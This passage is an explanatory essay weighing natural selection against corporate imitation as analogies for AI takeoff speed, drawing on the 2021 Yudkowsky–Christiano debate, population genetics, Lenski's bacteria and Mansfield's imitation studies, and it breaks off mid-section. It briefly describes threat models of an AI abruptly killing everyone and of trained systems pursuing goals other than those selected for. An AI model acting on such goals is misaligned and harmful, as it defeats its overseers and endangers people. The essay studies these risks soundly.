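# Natural selection or firms copying one another: which is the better analogy for AI progress?

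## What are the two analogies, and where did the dispute begin?

People who forecast AI progress often reason from an older process whose course they know. Some use natural selection, in which a population changes without foresight because heritable variants reproduce at different rates. Natural selection produced one species, humans, whose abilities far exceed those of every other. Other forecasters use industry, where rivals adopt a company's better product or method, often within months or years. If AI progress resembles evolution, one project might end up far ahead of the rest, but if it resembles industry, several developers should stay fairly close together.

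Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who both worked on the risks of advanced AI, debated these analogies in a written conversation on 4 November 2021, published in February 2022. Yudkowsky was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He had argued about the speed of AI progress since at least 2008, when he debated the economist Robin Hanson in blog posts later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Christiano was a researcher at the Alignment Research Center and had earlier run the language model alignment team at OpenAI (Filan, 2021).

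Evolution came up in the transcript by Christiano and Yudkowsky because the two struggled to name a future event on which their expectations clearly differed. Yudkowsky suggested arguing about the past instead, since it is concrete and either of them could look up more detail. He first guessed that Christiano explained away human evolution by saying that evolution is much stupider than a human investor, and that investors running the genomes would have copied every success, so hominid brains would have developed among competitors. Christiano did not see why he had to explain away the human case, and said it looked nothing like Yudkowsky's account of AI either.

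Yudkowsky then asked Christiano to set aside underlying mechanisms and look only at the surface of events, where, he said, one corporation had won the entire race with zero competitors. Christiano granted that the extent to which the winner took all was more like Yudkowsky's picture of AI than his own, but he corrected "zero competitors" to "competitors who were tens of millions of years behind". Yudkowsky let the correction stand and summarized Christiano's explanation as "natural selection is nothing like human corporate managers copying each other". Christiano added that the delay had been reasonable for "the old game" but was long for "the new game", and Yudkowsky agreed. Christiano immediately said that this was not his only account, and argued that large coalitions of money and staff beat small ones.

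The figure of tens of millions of years is a guess about how long other species would have needed to catch up, and neither man derived it. Christiano also did not explain what the two games were, so his remark can be read in two ways. The delay may shrink because rivals can now copy the leader. Or it may shrink because everything, including the leader's own progress, happens faster in industry than in biology, in which case a rival only a year behind could still be hopelessly behind. Only the first reading supports Christiano's side of the argument.

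### What the two men were arguing about

Both expected transformative AI, meaning AI that affects the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. They disagreed about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond it. Takeoff is called fast or slow depending on how abrupt it is. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) had said he thought a continuous acceleration shared by many people was more likely than a breakthrough within a small group.

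He also proposed counting takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. World output currently doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, which works out at a little under 3% growth a year. Even a four-year doubling requires about 19% a year, faster than any large economy has sustained for long, and a one-year doubling requires 100%. In Christiano's slow takeoff, AI therefore changes the world a great deal before the most powerful systems exist.

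Yudkowsky rejected the picture of growth climbing through these stages. In the comments on *Takeoff speeds* that he and Christiano published from September 2021, he wrote that he mainly expected the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI abruptly killed everyone. He thought regulation and bureaucracy would keep weaker systems from showing up much in economic statistics, however clever they were. Christiano argued for a "slow takeoff", but Astral Codex Ten reports that he gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance.

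Christiano based his forecast on two generalisations about technology. He is surprised to see giant jumps on a problem when many people are working on it and making steady progress, and he thinks many people will usually be working on a problem if solving it is worth a lot of money. Transformative AI would be worth an enormous amount, so he expected it to come from a field with more work going into it than language models had in 2021. He agreed with Yudkowsky that his view depended on this assumption.

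Yudkowsky, by contrast, thought general intelligence has a central component that starts working once enough pieces come together. He compared the start of takeoff to adding a gear to a machine, after which things begin to happen, perhaps slowly at first, and then accumulate quickly. On the view he opposed, AI progress was more like a dial, where turning it up by 50% makes everything go 50% faster. He had already used human origins to make this point in September, when he told Christiano in an earlier conversation that at some sufficiently high level, things go "whooosh humans-from-hominids style".

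Just before they turned to evolution, Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed a small test case. On 3 November Yudkowsky brought up EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari video games from only 100,000 frames of play, and suggested that a leap of this size would refute Christiano's view as applied to current AI. The writer Gwern then estimated that the best comparable version of MuZero, an earlier DeepMind program, would have needed about four times as many frames. Christiano replied that earlier programs had probably made twofold and fourfold gains in single years, and that few people had been trying hard at this task. DeepMind published similar results almost immediately, so the outsiders who built EfficientZero had not pulled far ahead of the large laboratory.

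Yudkowsky conceded the point to Christiano but added that even if progress sometimes jumps, it will look steady in most weeks, so one has to judge the two views over a long run of cases. Christiano agreed that one Atari benchmark settled little. The episode does show that, for evidence, Christiano looks at how crowded a field was before a jump, while Yudkowsky looks for new techniques that make something possible at all.

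Astral Codex Ten explains why the dispute matters in practice. In a slow takeoff, people can test AI systems that fall slightly short of human ability and governments have time to respond, but no single actor controls the outcome. In a fast takeoff, the safety work has to be ready beforehand, with little chance of trial and error, and whoever builds the first such system may decide what happens next.

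### Four claims inside each analogy

Trading whole analogies doesn't settle an argument, because a determined arguer can always find another one. Astral Codex Ten calls this habit "reference class tennis". Yudkowsky cited nuclear weapons, Bitcoin and the Wright brothers, and Christiano answered with chess engines, ships and the Industrial Revolution, all of which have something in common with AI.

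Comparing natural selection with competition between firms is easier to check when split into four questions: how improvements arise, how they spread, how long rivals take to catch up, and whether one party ends up far ahead. Each analogy implies an answer to all four. Imitation here means that one firm or developer deliberately adopts a method or product feature that worked for another. Lag is the time between one developer reaching a capability and another matching it. A capability is something an AI system can do, as measured by tests or by useful work.

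| Question | Natural selection | Firms copying one another |
|---|---|---|
| How do improvements arise? | Through random changes, which selection then keeps or removes | Through deliberate design by people who want a particular result |
| How do they spread? | From parents to offspring; one species does not study another and adopt its successes | Through imitation across company boundaries |
| How long do rivals take to catch up? | Millions of years, if they ever do | Months or years |
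| Does one party end up far ahead? | It did once, with humans | Seldom for long |

The table shows only what would follow if the older process applied to AI unchanged. Neither man endorses a whole column as a description of AI, and one can accept some of a column's four answers without accepting the rest.

Deliberate design does not guarantee quick copying. One reader of a 2007 blog post by Yudkowsky commented that other corporations were likely to copy a successful idea without anything like biological reproduction. Another replied that advocates had urged American companies to adopt statistical quality control, a set of methods for reducing manufacturing defects, from the 1930s to the mid-1980s, but that few had done so. These are a commenter's recollections rather than a survey, but they are enough to show that firms can fail to copy methods they have been urged to adopt.

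A short lag does not guarantee a small difference in capability, either. If some measure of capability doubles every two years, a leader six months ahead is only about 1.2 times as capable as its follower. If the measure doubles every month, the same leader is 64 times as capable. So when progress is fast enough, one developer can pull far ahead even if others copy it quickly.

The exchange of November 2021 covered three separate questions. When Yudkowsky spoke of one corporation beating everyone, he was talking about who ended up ahead, and Christiano conceded that point. Christiano's figure of tens of millions of years was about the lag. Yudkowsky's line about corporate managers was about how improvements spread. He offered it as a summary of Christiano's explanation, and he did not dispute that natural selection cannot copy. He did dispute that copying would have changed the result. In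 a thought experiment about cheetahs, he argued that even investors able to imitate other species would have ignored early humans. The two men largely agreed about what had happened in evolution and that industry differs from it in being able to copy, but they disagreed about how much that difference explains.

### Where each man sets the evolutionary analogy aside

In the same exchange, Yudkowsky gave an example against himself, saying that he too dismisses human history when the subject is morality. He rejects the argument, which people sometimes make, that we have reason to expect kindness from AI because humans evolved a fair amount of it. He expects systems closer to the "paperclip maximiser", a hypothetical AI that pursues a worthless goal with great competence, and he has explained at length why we can infer little about them from human niceness.

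Yudkowsky can consistently use an analogy for one purpose and refuse it for another, but he has to explain which features of human evolution carry over to AI and why. So does Christiano when he sets aside the human lead. Yudkowsky did some of this in September 2021, when he wrote that generality in AI should be expected to grow at least somewhat differently because people, unlike evolution, are trying to build useful, general systems. He denied only that the difference was enough to make progress smooth, and he and Christiano argued this point using the example of chimpanzees.

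Christiano made his objections more explicit in June 2022 in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). He called natural selection "a relatively weak analogy" for machine-learning training, mainly because people can deliberately shape the training. He thought animal breeding was closer. If breeders had selected humans for friendliness and for accepting correction, he wrote, people would quite likely have those traits across the range of behaviour we now see. He also thought Yudkowsky applied the comparison with primate evolution poorly in predicting sharp gains in capability.

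Breeding and corporate imitation are alternatives to different uses of the evolutionary analogy, however. One use compares evolution with the training of a single model, and asks whether the system will end up wanting what its makers selected for. Yudkowsky still relies on it in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where he and Nate Soares argue that evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans use condoms. A critic of the book has proposed selective breeding as an alternative analogy for gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters step by step during training. The remark about corporate managers is about the other use, which compares evolution with a whole field of developers and concerns how far apart they will be. A person could accept the breeding analogy for training and still expect one developer to get far ahead of the rest.

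In the 2021 conversation, Christiano said he was willing to use the evolutionary comparison, and found it informative, on the question he cared about most, which was when AI systems will start to replace the people who design other machines. He expected that to begin years before any system could overpower humanity. He objected that Yudkowsky's version of the comparison had no counterpart to AI helping with research.

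Long before he encountered Christiano's argument, Yudkowsky (2007) argued in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* that corporations compete and sometimes die but do not evolve as organisms do. A spin-off resembles its parent company too loosely for small advantages to build up over many generations. A firm's complicated features come mostly from human design, and bankruptcies add only a little selection. His case for a sudden leap in AI rests on the claim that human evolution reveals something about intelligence itself. That would hold even among developers who, unlike species, design deliberately and watch one another closely.

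## How does natural selection build and spread an improvement?

Natural selection works on a population whose members differ, pass on some of their differences, and leave unequal numbers of offspring. The comparison with industry depends on how often a useful change gets lost and how many generations it takes to reach the whole population.

### The Price equation

George Price, who came to evolutionary theory after working as a chemist and science journalist, found a formula for the change from one generation to the next. In its simplest form it reads:

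change in average trait = covariance(relative fitness, trait)

Relative fitness is an individual's number of offspring divided by the population's average. The covariance between a trait and relative fitness is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring.

Suppose a third of a population has fur 10 mm long, a third 20 mm and a third 30 mm, and that these groups leave an average of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 offspring per animal. Average fur length is 20 mm and average fitness is 1. The covariance is the average of each length times its fitness (9, 20 and 33, which average 20.67) minus the product of the two averages (20). So fur lengthens by 0.67 mm in one generation. Counting the offspring directly gives the same answer, since the short-furred animals fall to 30% of the population and the long-furred ones rise to 36.7%.

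The change in average fur length depends on relative rather than absolute fitness. If a mild winter doubled every animal's number of offspring, the average would still rise by 0.67 mm. The change also depends on how much fur length varies. If the three lengths were 19, 20 and 21 mm, and each extra millimetre helped as much as before, the rise would be a hundred times smaller.

The short formula assumes that the young have exactly their parents' fur. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) gives the full version, which adds a second term for systematic differences between parents and offspring. Suppose the young's fur length is halfway between their parent's and the old average of 20 mm. Selection still contributes 0.67 mm, but the second term removes 0.33 mm, half the gain, within a generation. Selection can therefore build little without good copying fidelity, the accuracy with which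 a trait is passed on.

Gardner also stresses that the equation follows from definitions alone. It divides a change into its parts but does not predict how much change will occur. To predict that, biologists need a model of how a population reproduces.

### A mutation with a 3% advantage

Biologists write a mutation's advantage as *s*. If its carriers leave 1.03 times as many offspring as everyone else, *s* = 0.03. Yudkowsky uses this example in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007) and calls 3% a large advantage for a mutation. Park, Simon and Krug give 1% to 5% as the typical range in experiments with bacteria in *The speed of evolution in large asexual populations* (2009).

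Most mutations that give a small advantage disappear. A new mutation starts in a single individual, which may leave no offspring, however good its genes are. According to *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context*, about 37% of new mutations with a small advantage are lost this way in the first generation alone.

A mutation dies out only if the line of descent from every one of the carrier's offspring dies out. If *p* is the chance that the mutation survives, and the number of offspring varies at random around an average of 1 + *s*, then *p* = 1 − e^(−(1 + *s*)*p*). For small *s*, the solution is close to 2*s*. A 3% advantage gives about a 6% chance of survival (5.8% without the approximation), so roughly sixteen out of every seventeen such mutations die out. A simulation in *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations*, with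 250,000 individuals and 200,000 repetitions for each value of *s*, closely matched the 2*s* rule for small advantages.

Harmful mutations are far less likely to spread. A standard formula that Park and colleagues quote gives a mutation with a 1% disadvantage about four chances in 100 billion of spreading to every member of a population of only 1,000.

A mutation that survives the risky early generations spreads at a predictable pace. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by 3% each generation (*s* = 0.03). In a population of *N*, that ratio must rise from about 1:*N* to about *N*:1, which takes roughly 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations, or 768 for *N* = 100,000. The mutation takes about 230 generations to reach 1% of the population, another 306 to reach 99%, and another 230 to replace the rest. Population size makes little difference to the total, which rises only to 875 if the population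 is five times as large.

Bacteria in the laboratory experiment described below go through about 6.6 generations a day, so 768 generations would take them 116 days. The same number of human generations would take about 19,200 years, assuming 25 years each. But humans carry two copies of most genes, and *Fixation Time for Competing Beneficial Mutations and Their Genomic Footprint* (Stephan, 2025) gives a different formula for such species. With the same inputs, it yields about 1,160 generations, or 29,000 years.

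These figures don't include the wait for the mutation to occur. Yudkowsky puts the error rate in copying DNA at about one in 100 million per base (one letter of the genetic code) per generation. If the improvement requires one particular change at one particular base, a population of 100,000 produces it about once every thousand generations. Since each occurrence has a 6% chance of spreading, the first one that spreads takes nearly 17,000 generations to arrive on average, more than twenty times as long as it then takes to spread. The wait is shorter if many different mutations would work equally well.

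### Why a species cannot borrow an improvement

A gene normally spreads by its carriers having offspring, so it stays within the species. In Yudkowsky's example, a better venom in snakes does nothing for foxes or lions. Foxes would need their own mutations, starting from fox anatomy, and would face the same long odds at every step. He contrasts this with a market, where someone earning 20% on an investment soon attracts more capital, and competitors set up the same business. A gene has no investors or imitators, so it spreads as Henry Ford's business would have if he had to sell each car to buy the parts for 1.01 more.

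Improvements can also be hard to combine within a species. When organisms reproduce without sex, useful mutations that arise in two individuals can end up in one genome only if a descendant of one individual happens to acquire the other's mutation. In a large population, several improved lines then grow at once and slow one another's spread, which biologists call clonal interference. Under an approximate formula in Park and colleagues, the speed of adaptation rises with the logarithm of population size, so a population of a trillion adapts only twice as fast as one of a million. Sexual reproduction eases this problem by bringing separate mutations together. Engineers at rival firms can also combine their improvements if each finds out what the other has done.

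Natural selection also can't favor a change because it will be useful later. Suppose mutation B gives a 5% advantage, but only to individuals that already have mutation A. While 1% of the population carries A, the average advantage of B is 0.05%, and its chance of spreading is 0.1%. So B is unlikely to spread until A is common, which may take a thousand generations, and a third mutation that depends on B is unlikely to spread until B is common too. If A is slightly harmful by itself, the sequence will hardly ever begin, even if A and B together would be very beneficial.

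Yudkowsky notes that a programmer, unlike natural selection, can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. The first ninety-nine parts don't have to be useful before the last one is finished. This difference in how improvements arise would remain even if species could copy one another.

### Genes that do cross between species

Bacteria are an exception to the rule about species. Many carry plasmids, small pieces of DNA separate from the main chromosome, which they can pass to other bacteria, including those of other species.

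The gene *mcr-1*, a well-studied case, protects bacteria against colistin, one of the few drugs left for some highly resistant infections. Researchers in China reported it in 2015, in bacteria from pigs, retail meat and hospital patients. Until then, according to *mcr‐Mediated Colistin Resistance in Escherichia coli*, experts believed that colistin resistance came mostly from mutations in the chromosome, which bacteria cannot easily pass to others. *A Review on Colistin Resistance* reports that the plasmid carrying the gene moved into recipient cells at a rate between one in ten and one in a thousand. Within a few years, researchers had found the gene in more than 50 countries, and *Overview of polymyxin resistance in Enterobacteriaceae* lists several genera of bacteria that carry it.

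All circulating copies of mcr-1 apparently descend from a single event between 2002 and 2008, when a mobile stretch of DNA picked up the gene, according to *The global distribution and spread of the mobilized colistin resistance gene mcr-1*, which analyzed 457 samples. Both reviews also mention the gene in Chinese poultry samples from the 1980s, which fits this account only if those early copies have no descendants in circulation now. The gene therefore took roughly ten to fifteen years to spread worldwide, which is closer to the pace of industry than to the millions of years in the evolutionary column of the comparison.

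Plasmids move between bacteria whether or not the genes they carry are useful, however, so bacteria did not pick out *mcr-1* because it worked. Farmers, especially in Asia, mixed colistin into animal feed, which selected for bacteria carrying the gene. The gene is also short, at 1,626 bases, and works in many hosts without many other changes. A trait that depends on many genes acting together, as the human brain does, could hardly spread this way. So evolution can spread a ready-made component quickly once a channel exists, but this exception gives other apes no way to catch up with humans.

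### Lenski's bacteria

The formulas above describe idealised populations. The best-known long-term test of selection is an experiment that the biologist Richard Lenski began in 1988 with the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. He set up twelve populations from two ancestors that differed only by two mutations with no effect on fitness. As *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* describes, each population lives in 10 ml of liquid with a small amount of glucose. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh liquid, where it grows back a hundredfold in about 6.6 doublings. Every 500 generations, they freeze a sample of each population. They can later revive these bacteria and put them in the same flask as their descendants to see which grow faster.

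*The stagnation paradox* reports that the populations had evolved for 73,500 generations when the team froze them during the COVID-19 pandemic. Fitness rose quickly at first and then more and more slowly. A formula fitted to the first 50,000 generations gives average fitness relative to the ancestor as (0.00515*t* + 1)^0.095, where *t* is the number of generations. By this formula, the bacteria were 46% fitter than their ancestor after 10,000 generations and 72% fitter after 60,000.

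The populations showed no sign of reaching a fitness ceiling over 60,000 generations (about 25 years in the laboratory, or 1.5 million years for humans), although biologists had often assumed that a population in constant conditions would eventually run out of improvements. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) reports more than 1,100 new competitions, using nine of the populations at 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000 generations. All nine improved between generations 40,000 and 60,000, and the measured gain was 5.1%. The formula without a limit predicted 3.9%, and a rival formula with an upper limit predicted 1.3%.

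Fitness here means success in direct competition under these conditions. The bacteria became fitter without getting better at everything. *The stagnation paradox* points out that, when grown separately, the evolved populations yield fewer cells than the ancestor does.

One of the twelve populations departed from this gradual pattern by evolving the ability to live on citrate. The researchers had added citrate to the liquid for a chemical purpose, and the ancestor could not use it as food under these conditions. The new ability raised the population's density to about 200 million cells per millilitre, roughly four times the ancestor's. None of the other eleven populations had evolved this ability by the time of the 2015 study.

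These results give some support to both sides of the AI dispute. Average fitness followed a smooth curve for tens of thousands of generations, as Christiano would expect of a technology that many people are improving. But one lineage gained access to a resource that the others never reached, which looks more like Yudkowsky's account of human origins. The flasks were separate, so the other eleven populations could not have acquired the successful genes even in the way that bacteria acquire *mcr-1*. The experiment therefore shows how long a lead can last without copying, but not with it.

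### Do corporations evolve?

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Yudkowsky argues that firms do not evolve as organisms do. He was replying to Perry Metzger, who had claimed that selection pressure exists wherever competitors for limited resources can pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky asked how much selection pressure, and listed seven conditions that together are enough to produce complex adaptations. The table compares Lenski's bacteria and corporations on each condition. Yudkowsky did not go through the list for firms line by line, so some entries in the last column are inferences from his argument.

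| Condition | Lenski's bacteria | Corporations |
|---|---|---|
| The entities replicate | Cells divide several times a day | A few create spin-offs |
| Their characteristics vary substantially | Yes, through mutation | Yes, widely |
| Their rates of reproduction vary substantially | Yes, fitter lines displace others | Survival varies, but most never reproduce |
| Characteristics and reproduction stay correlated | Yes, under constant conditions | Doubtful, since markets and managers change |
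| Characteristics pass on accurately over many generations | Yes, in DNA | No, the resemblance is loose |
| New individuals often replace much of the population | Yes, daily | Slowly |
| All this continues for many rounds | More than 70,000 generations | About ten generations at most |

His argument depends mostly on the condition that inheritance is accurate. Much of a company's character comes from its senior people, and when a company splits, its chief executive can go to only one of the resulting companies. If each spin-off kept half of what made its parent unusual, only a sixteenth would remain after four generations, and newer influences would swamp any earlier selection. DNA preserves a useful gene long enough for a second to build on it, and then a third.

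Bankruptcy removes badly run firms, so the survivors are better than average. Yudkowsky compares this to stars. Those that burn out quickly are less likely to be in the sky when we look, but a long-lived star does not pass its longevity on to new stars, so stars never build up complicated machinery for lasting longer. He also measures the effect in bits, where one bit of information halves the number of possibilities. If half of all firms go bankrupt, survival supplies one bit, and if nine out of ten do, it supplies a little over three. Specifying a complex feature of a company takes hundreds of bits, so nearly all of them have to come from the people who designed the feature.

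Selection needs variation as well as accurate copying, as the nanodevices in his title show. Engineers could encrypt a self-copying machine's building instructions so that any error made them unreadable. Its descendants would then be virtually identical, leaving almost no differences for selection to act on.

This is a good argument against expecting firms to acquire complex features as organisms do, but it is narrower than its title suggests. One reader objected that selection can matter a lot without building anything complex. For example, a single self-copying machine with a broken off-switch could take over after one round of selection. Another cited Eric Beinhocker's *The Origin of Wealth*, which treats the business plan rather than the company as the unit of selection, and claimed that business plans meet all of Yudkowsky's conditions. A third doubted that people copy something as vague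 as a business plan very accurately. But a later comment pointed out that companies also pass on documents and computer programs, which can be copied exactly.

Yudkowsky's argument also doesn't explain how a good method spreads from the firm that designed it to all the others. The formula for a spreading mutation suggests that differences in growth would rarely be enough. Suppose one of a hundred equal-sized firms has a method that makes it grow 3% a year faster than the rest, and nobody copies it. The method would take about 300 years to spread through the industry. With a 30% advantage, it would still take about 35. When a modest improvement becomes standard within a decade or two, it must have spread mainly by imitation.

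George Weinberg, the reader who said that other corporations would probably copy a successful idea, was therefore describing something that Yudkowsky's conditions do not cover. Shakespeare's_Fool, the commenter who replied about statistical quality control, added that few companies had adopted these methods even after the Baldrige award for quality was established in 1987, and that few managers had heard of the design of experiments, a related technique.

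Weinberg did concede that he should perhaps have written that other firms "conceivably could" copy a good idea, and that even the company where an idea originates may fail to recognise it. He still maintained that ideas can spread without anything like biological reproduction, and called it an interesting question why they so seldom do. Christiano needs a stronger claim than that, because rivals limit a leader's advantage only if they actually copy its ideas in time.

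## How do firms copy one another, and does copying speed progress?

Economists who model an industry as an evolving population usually treat imitation as the counterpart of biological reproduction. In an early example, *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Armen Alchian of the University of California, Los Angeles, matched heredity with imitation, mutation with innovation, and natural selection with profit.

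Alchian was writing after a long argument about how businesses make decisions. *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (Levallois, 2008) traces the argument to 1939, when Robert Hall and Charles Hitch reported that businessmen set prices by a rule of thumb based on full costs and ignored the calculations in economics textbooks. Alchian replied that an economist can often predict which kinds of firm will do well without knowing how managers think, because profitable firms survive and loss-making ones disappear. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. Anyone who knows which road that is can say where the travellers who are still moving will be, although none of them chose it for a good reason.

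Alchian also warned against treating long success as proof of skill. He used an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. About a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and if heirs took over the games, about a dozen would still be going after a thousand. A company may likewise have lasted a century through luck, and we can't tell without knowing how many companies started out.

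Alchian then added to his account managers who try to succeed but can't see far ahead. They copy what successful firms have in common, which is how an industry ends up with a conventional markup or a "proper" advertising budget. Copying also protects managers from blame, since failing with a conventional method looks less reckless than failing with a new one. It also produces some innovation by accident, because a firm that imitates badly may pick up a feature it never intended, profit from it, and see other firms copy it.

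Nelson and Winter (1982), in *An evolutionary theory of economic change*, turned this outline into a fuller theory. Their basic unit is the routine, an established way of doing something, such as scheduling a factory or deciding what to research. Routines persist in a firm much as genes persist in a lineage. Profitable firms keep their routines and expand, while a firm that is doing badly searches for better ones by trying its own changes or looking at what other firms do. Much of the knowledge in a routine is tacit, so the people who use it couldn't fully write it down. This helps a firm keep its routines but makes them hard for others to copy exactly.

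### How imitation differs from inheritance

A firm can copy a method from an unrelated rival, whereas a fox can't inherit a trait from a snake. Methods can therefore spread without successful firms growing or unsuccessful ones failing. Managers also have some idea of what worked, even if Alchian is right that the idea is often poor, so they can choose what to copy. The imitator also gets every improvement made since the method was introduced, while an animal that learns a better way to hunt doesn't pass the skill on in its genes.

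In the Price equation, the covariance term measures how much an industry's average practice changes because profitable firms grow and the rest shrink. The second term measures how much it changes because firms change what they do, such as by copying a rival. In the fur example, the second term cancelled half of the gain from selection, but in industry it can supply most of the gain. The method that let one firm in a hundred grow 3% a year faster would have needed about 300 years to spread by growth alone, but if a single rival of equal size had copied it, the method's share of the industry would have doubled at once.

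Imitation can therefore work without a long line of offspring that closely resemble their parents, which Yudkowsky found missing in corporations. But it still requires accurate copying, and Alchian, Nelson and Winter all expected copies to be imperfect.

### How long copying takes and what it costs

In *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation* (1961), the economist Edwin Mansfield studied how twelve important innovations spread among firms in four industries. In his model, a firm is more likely to adopt a technique if many competitors already use it, if it is very profitable, and if it requires little investment. The number of users then follows an S-shaped curve, as it does when a useful mutation spreads. The curve rises slowly at first, fastest when half the firms have adopted the technique, and slowly again at the end.

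The industries were coal, steel, railways and brewing, and the innovations included the continuous mining machine and the continuous wide strip mill for rolling steel. Mansfield writes in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that it generally took more than ten years for all the major firms to begin using such a technique. Some firms took decades, while others followed the innovator very quickly. If an industry has twelve major firms and the number using a technique rises from one to eleven in ten years, the ratio of users to non-users rises from 1:11 to 11:1. That is growth of 62% a year, compared with 3% a generation for the mutation with a 3% advantage. This is very fast by biological standards, but an innovator in such an industry still had years in which some large competitors had not adopted the technique.

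Many of these firms could buy the new machine from a supplier, but reproducing a rival's own product is a different task. In 1981, Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published the first systematic measurements of this kind of copying. They studied 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the northeastern United States. For each product, they compared the innovator's spending and time, from the start of applied research to launch, with those of a firm imitating it legally. The costs included factory equipment, marketing and, if there was a patent, designing around it. Imitators had already copied 34 of the products. For the other 14, the researchers relied on detailed estimates from the innovating firm.

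Mansfield reports that imitation cost, on average, about 65% as much as innovation and took about 70% as long. But the cost ratio was below 0.40 or above 0.90 for about half of the products, and the time ratio was below 0.40 or above 1.00 for about half. For one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing had. The copies in these cases were no better than the originals, but the innovator often had know-how from long experience with related products, which its patents did not reveal and its rivals could not easily get.

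A time ratio above 1 hurts a follower more when the leader keeps releasing new products. Suppose the leader develops and launches a new generation every two years, and the follower copies each one in order, starting once the product is out and the previous copy is finished. With a ratio of 0.7, every copy arrives 1.4 years after the original. With a ratio of 1.2, each copy takes 2.4 years, so the first is 2.4 years late, the fifth is four years late, and the delay keeps growing. The follower could reduce the delay by skipping a generation, but only if it can make the newest product without first learning to make the previous one.

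Firms sometimes learn what their rivals are developing before it launches. Mansfield (1985) found, using data from 100 American firms, that competitors generally knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year. Adams, Clemmons and Stephan (2004), in *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, point out that copying takes longer than this, because the imitator has to do its own development after it gets the information.

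Combining the two sets of figures gives a rough timeline for copying. If a product took five years to develop, a rival that learned the details a year after launch and needed 70% of the original time would have its copy ready four and a half years after launch. A rival that heard of the project early could start its own version much sooner. Competitors imitated 60% of the successful patented products in the 1981 sample within four years of introduction.

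Some of this information passes between engineers. In *The Sources of Innovation*, von Hippel (1988) explains that much of the know-how a firm needs is too specialized to be published. An engineer who lacks it must either work it out, which can be slow and expensive, or ask someone who knows. The people most likely to know often work for competitors with similar products.

Firms can also learn from one another's published research. Adams and his co-authors took about 2.4 million scientific papers from leading American universities and 240,000 from companies with large research budgets, and measured how long after publication other papers were most likely to cite them. When companies cited other companies' papers, the most common lag was about three and a half years. Among universities, it ranged from 1.75 years in physics to 4.25 years in computer science. Another version of the study, *How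 Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, compares papers and patented technology from the same companies, and gives lags of 3.3 years for papers and 4.8 years for patented technology. Openly published work therefore seems to spread faster, but the comparison is rough, because a citation doesn't show that anyone used the idea, and patent examiners and lawyers add many of the citations in patents.

The delay before competitors appear has also shrunk. Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, measured the time between the commercial introduction of 46 major product innovations in the United States and the entry of later competitors. It averaged almost 33 years around 1900 and 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. They attribute most of the change to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms, which reduced the first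 firm's cost advantage, and some of it to larger markets. Mansfield describes a similar trend inside multinational companies. The share of technologies less than five years old among those that American parent companies transferred to subsidiaries in developed countries rose from about 27% in the 1960s to about 75% in 1969 to 1978.

These figures support the claim, made in the comparison of the two analogies, that copying takes months or years, at least in recent decades, though they point more to years than to months. But Agarwal and Gort measured when competitors entered a market, and a new entrant can be far behind the original firm in quality, cost or sales, so their figures don't show how long competitors took to catch up.

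### Does easy copying discourage invention?

Copying spreads a good method to more users, but it also takes profit from the firm that paid to develop it. If imitation is cheap enough, firms may not bother to innovate. Mansfield and his colleagues studied patents, which exist to make copying harder, to try to find out how much copying discourages innovation.

Patents were a modest obstacle to copying. The firms in the 1981 study estimated that a patent raised the cost of imitation by a median of 11%. The figure was about 30% for prescription drugs, whose composition a competitor can often determine quickly, but about 10% for chemicals and 7% for electronics and machinery. The firms thought patents had delayed the first imitators by less than a few months for about half of the innovations, and by four years or more for about 15%. For two unpatented products, a patent would have made copying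 cheaper, because the innovator would have had to disclose what it was keeping secret.

The firms said they would not have introduced about half of their patented innovations without patent protection, but most of those were drugs. Without drugs, the share was less than a quarter. In a later survey of 100 firms, those making office equipment, motor vehicles, rubber and textiles all said patents had not been essential to any of their inventions between 1981 and 1983. These are managers' answers to a hypothetical question, and Mansfield advises caution about them. Still, firms in most of these industries regularly introduced products that others could copy for about two-thirds of the original cost, apparently because they expected to make enough money before imitators arrived.

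Copying passes much of the benefit of an innovation to other people. For 17 industrial innovations that Mansfield and his co-workers studied in the 1970s, the median annual return was 25% to the innovating firm and 56% to society as a whole, including customers and other firms. In *Microeconomic Policy and Technological Change*, Mansfield reports that the gap tended to be larger for important innovations and for those that competitors could imitate cheaply. As he says, an analysis of about 20 innovations can't settle much, but it fits Christiano's expectation that valuable advances attract competitors. Du Pont's nylon was an important exception, Mansfield notes, because it would have been extremely difficult to imitate legally. In other cases, a competitor could put a "me-too" product on the market at little cost. New production processes may be harder to copy than new products, because a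 firm can keep a process inside its own factory.

### Why profitable methods often fail to spread

Mansfield's product study mostly covered innovations that somebody had copied, but studies of whole industries show how much goes uncopied. Syverson's *What Determines Productivity?* (2011) compares American factories within narrowly defined manufacturing industries. A factory at the 90th percentile of productivity typically produces 1.92 times as much as one at the 10th percentile with the same measured labour, equipment and materials. Research cited in the paper found ratios above five in China and India.

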